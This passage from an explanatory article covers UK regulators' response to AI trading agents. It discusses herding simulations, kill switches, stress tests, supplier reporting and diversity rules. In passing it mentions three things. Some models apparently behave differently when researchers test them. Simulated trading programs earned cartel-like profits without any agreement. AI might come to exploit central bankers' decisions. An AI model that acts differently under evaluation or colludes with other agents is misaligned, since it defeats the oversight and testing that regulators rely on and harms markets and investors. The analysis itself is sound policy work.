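The discussion followed criticism from Parliament. In January the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise financial policy, accused the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed the public and the financial system to potentially serious harm, Computer Weekly reported. The committee wanted AI-specific stress tests, and it wanted the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud companies under the UK's regime for critical third parties by the end of the year. That regime lets regulators directly oversee suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial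 system.

Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the criticism. Her letter of 1 April listed years of consultations, surveys and meetings with firms. The most relevant new work was with foreign authorities, on simulations to find out when trading agents might herd and worsen market stress. She agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise the separate AI test the committee had asked for. Instead, the Bank would develop AI scenarios and take them into account in its broader tests.

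The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was fairly pleased with the Bank but much less pleased with the Treasury, which had not yet designated any suppliers. Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, quotes her as "perplexed at the apparent inertia". A minister told the committee to expect the first decisions on designation during 2026.

Breeden went further in her June speech, saying that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic". The Bank was experimenting with simulation methods alongside the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. In this work, called Project Logos, LLM agents manage portfolios in an artificial market so that researchers can examine which features of the agents' design lead to herding.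 She said the project could also explore whether agents' goals should include public policy objectives, and whether markets need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* describes the speech as a potential shift after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

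In September Breeden acknowledged that there was no blueprint for an emergency shut-off. At the end of that month the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). The government had already rejected a broader legal power to shut down rogue AI of any kind, stating that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (LBC, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). A switch for trading would be much narrower, because it would only have to keep orders out of a market.

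In November the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited, but it wanted safeguards to increase as agents gained authority. In the survey published in October, 46% of the firms that gave detailed answers had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, according to Business Quarter. These figures cover all kinds of work, so they are weak evidence about trading.

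The committee of MPs made a reasonable argument, since the Bank's work in 2026 has produced speeches, surveys and simulations but no safeguard designed for AI trading. However, few agents trade by themselves yet, and China's experience showed that a market-wide control can do harm if its settings are wrong.

### What would an AI kill switch remove?

Suppose buyers have placed orders for £100 million of shares at prices within 1% of the current price, and £60 million of those orders come from AI agents. If other investors sell £80 million of shares while the agents are active, the price falls by less than 1%. If an authority switches the agents off, only £40 million of those orders remain, and the other £40 million of shares must sell for more than 1% below the current price.

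The result changes if the agents are also the main sellers. If £70 million of the £80 million for sale comes from agents, switching them all off leaves £10 million of selling and £40 million of buying, and the price steadies. An authority would therefore need to know within seconds whether most of the agents were buying or selling. In the flash crash of 2010, fast traders first bought and then sold, so the right decision would have changed within minutes.

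Traders would also act in anticipation of an AI kill switch. The switch could produce a stronger magnet effect than an ordinary circuit breaker, because it would trap the agents' owners while everyone else kept trading. A fund that expected to lose its agent after a 7% fall might tell the agent to sell everything after a 5% fall. Other traders might try to push the price down to the trigger, knowing that some buyers would then disappear.

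Halting the whole market avoids much of this, because it stops buyers and sellers together and nobody has to decide which orders came from AI. But a faulty agent may still be faulty when trading resumes 15 minutes later, so a more selective switch would be useful too. EU rules already require exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders, so an authority could ask them to disconnect the firms whose agents run on a faulty model, but only if it knew which firms those were.

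The economist Markus Brunnermeier doubts that kill switches can do much. At the Federal Reserve's annual conference at Jackson Hole in August, he presented slides with the words "kill switch illusion" next to a call for stress tests of dependence on technology. He presumably meant that an economy that relies on AI systems cannot easily turn them off. In markets, this problem would be most serious if an authority cut off an AI supplier's entire service, because banks would also lose the systems that use it for research or fraud checks.

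### Comparing the other proposals

Most of the alternatives work before a crisis starts:

| Proposal | What it might prevent | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stress tests with many AI agents | Simultaneous selling under similar rules | Agents may behave differently in a test |
| Reporting of AI models and suppliers | Hidden dependence on one supplier | Names reveal little about how agents trade |
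| Diversity requirements | Many firms failing because of one supplier | Some firms must use a worse model |
| Instructions or goals that favour stability | Trend-following and selling into a fall | Firms that comply may earn less |
| Faster central-bank lending | Runs on sound institutions | Firms may take more risk |

**Stress tests.** A conventional stress test estimates what each firm would lose if prices fell by a given amount. A test with many agents would let their orders move the price, show them the new price and let them trade again. If 30 firms' agents all sold half their shares when volatility reached the same level, the test would reveal this before a real crash. But results from artificial markets can depend on small details, as the conflicting bubble experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o showed. Breeden also pointed to evidence that some models behave differently when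 researchers test them. And firms update their agents often, so a result from January may not describe the agents trading in June. So a test that finds dangerous behaviour is more informative than one that finds none.

One safeguard is better reporting on how firms use AI. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from the world's largest economies, urged authorities to close gaps in their data. Its report, *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, listed dependence on a few suppliers and more correlated trading among the main risks. A follow-up in October 2025 found that monitoring was still at an early stage and that authorities lacked consistent, comparable data. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey firms only every two years, although AI systems change every few months.

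A register of the AI models firms use would be fairly cheap, but it could miss the rules that make agents sell. Supervisors could summarise it as the chance that two randomly chosen pounds are managed with the same model, which is the sum of the squared market shares. If one model manages 80% of the money and two others 10% each, the chance is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 66%. With ten equal models, it is 10%. In Kohli's simulation, lowering this chance did not reduce the losses from forced selling, but varying the agents' risk rules did. Firms should therefore report when their agents are set to sell, as well as which model they use.

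**Diversity.** Firms have little reason to choose a less accurate model for the sake of the market, so diversity probably needs a rule or a subsidy. A limit on each supplier's share would help most with outages. If one supplier's service fails, a firm with a second supplier can keep working, even if both suppliers' models make similar decisions. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers, 2026) reports that the Bank drew this lesson in November from failures at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. A limit would do less to reduce shared errors, since LLMs from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Brunnermeier favours rules that make it cheaper to switch suppliers, which could reduce dependence without forcing anyone to buy a worse product.

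**Instructions and goals.** Prompts against extrapolation reduced overpricing in Ouyang and Sui's laboratory market, where every agent received them. Building stability into an agent's goals would go further. For example, a developer could subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it sold into a rapidly falling market. If selling first would save the fund £500,000, a penalty equivalent to £50,000 would be too small to stop the sale, but a £1 million penalty would make the agent hold on at its clients' expense. Holding on may conflict with a fund manager's legal duty to those clients. Regulators would have to apply the penalty to every firm and check that the agents followed it.

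**Central-bank lending.** The Bank of England took five days to step in during the 2022 government bond crisis. It has since set up a facility that can lend to pension funds and insurers against government bonds in a crisis, but officials still decide when to open it. Danielsson and Uthemann's proposal for lending that starts automatically would remove the wait for that decision. The usual objection is that firms will borrow more if they expect a rescue.

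In a newer objection, Brunnermeier argued at Jackson Hole that AI may soon predict central bankers' decisions almost perfectly and find ways to profit from them, according to Reuters' *At Jackson Hole, global central bankers glimpse dystopian AI future* (2026). If that happens, he sees a case for central banks to reveal less about their intentions, but lending that starts automatically has to follow a known rule.

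The severity of this conflict depends on what the central bank promises. If it promised to buy a bond whenever the price fell to £90, an agent that bought at £91 would risk only £1, so agents could safely borrow heavily to buy at that price. A promise to lend against good collateral, at a higher interest rate than the market normally charges, would give agents much less to exploit, since they would still bear any loss on the bond.

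### The case for existing rules

The UK's trading rules are mostly technology-neutral, so they apply to what a firm does, whatever tools it uses. The main argument for keeping them that way is that a sudden mass of sell orders does the same damage whether it comes from an LLM, a spreadsheet or a person. Circuit breakers, order limits and bans on manipulation already cover all three. Rules written only for AI would need a definition of AI, which would soon go out of date. Firms could also avoid such rules by relabelling their programs or having a trader submit the orders.

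Breeden defended this approach in her April letter. When the Bank and the FCA asked in 2022 how their rules should apply to AI, many respondents saw no regulatory barrier to using it responsibly, but firms are inclined to say this about rules they already follow. Knight Capital's faulty router in 2012 is better evidence, because simple, neutral controls would have stopped it if Knight had connected them.

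Most existing rules apply to one firm at a time, and so does much of the newer guidance. Business Quarter reports that the FSB put forward 12 practices for responsible AI adoption in 2026, covering areas such as management oversight, testing and incident management. A firm could follow all 12 and still have an agent that sells at the same moment as every other firm's. System-wide stress tests and better reporting would address this. Both could apply to any technology, since the automatic selling rules of 1987 would have been just as worth reporting as AI agents are now.

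Existing rules fit AI agents least well when those rules depend on what people intended or agreed. US competition law, for example, generally requires an agreement before it treats coordinated behaviour as a cartel. The trading programs in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulations earned cartel-like profits without any agreement, so a prosecutor might have nothing to charge their owners with. Lawmakers could close this gap by judging conduct by its effect on prices, but such a rule could also catch traders who had independently and honestly reached the same conclusion.
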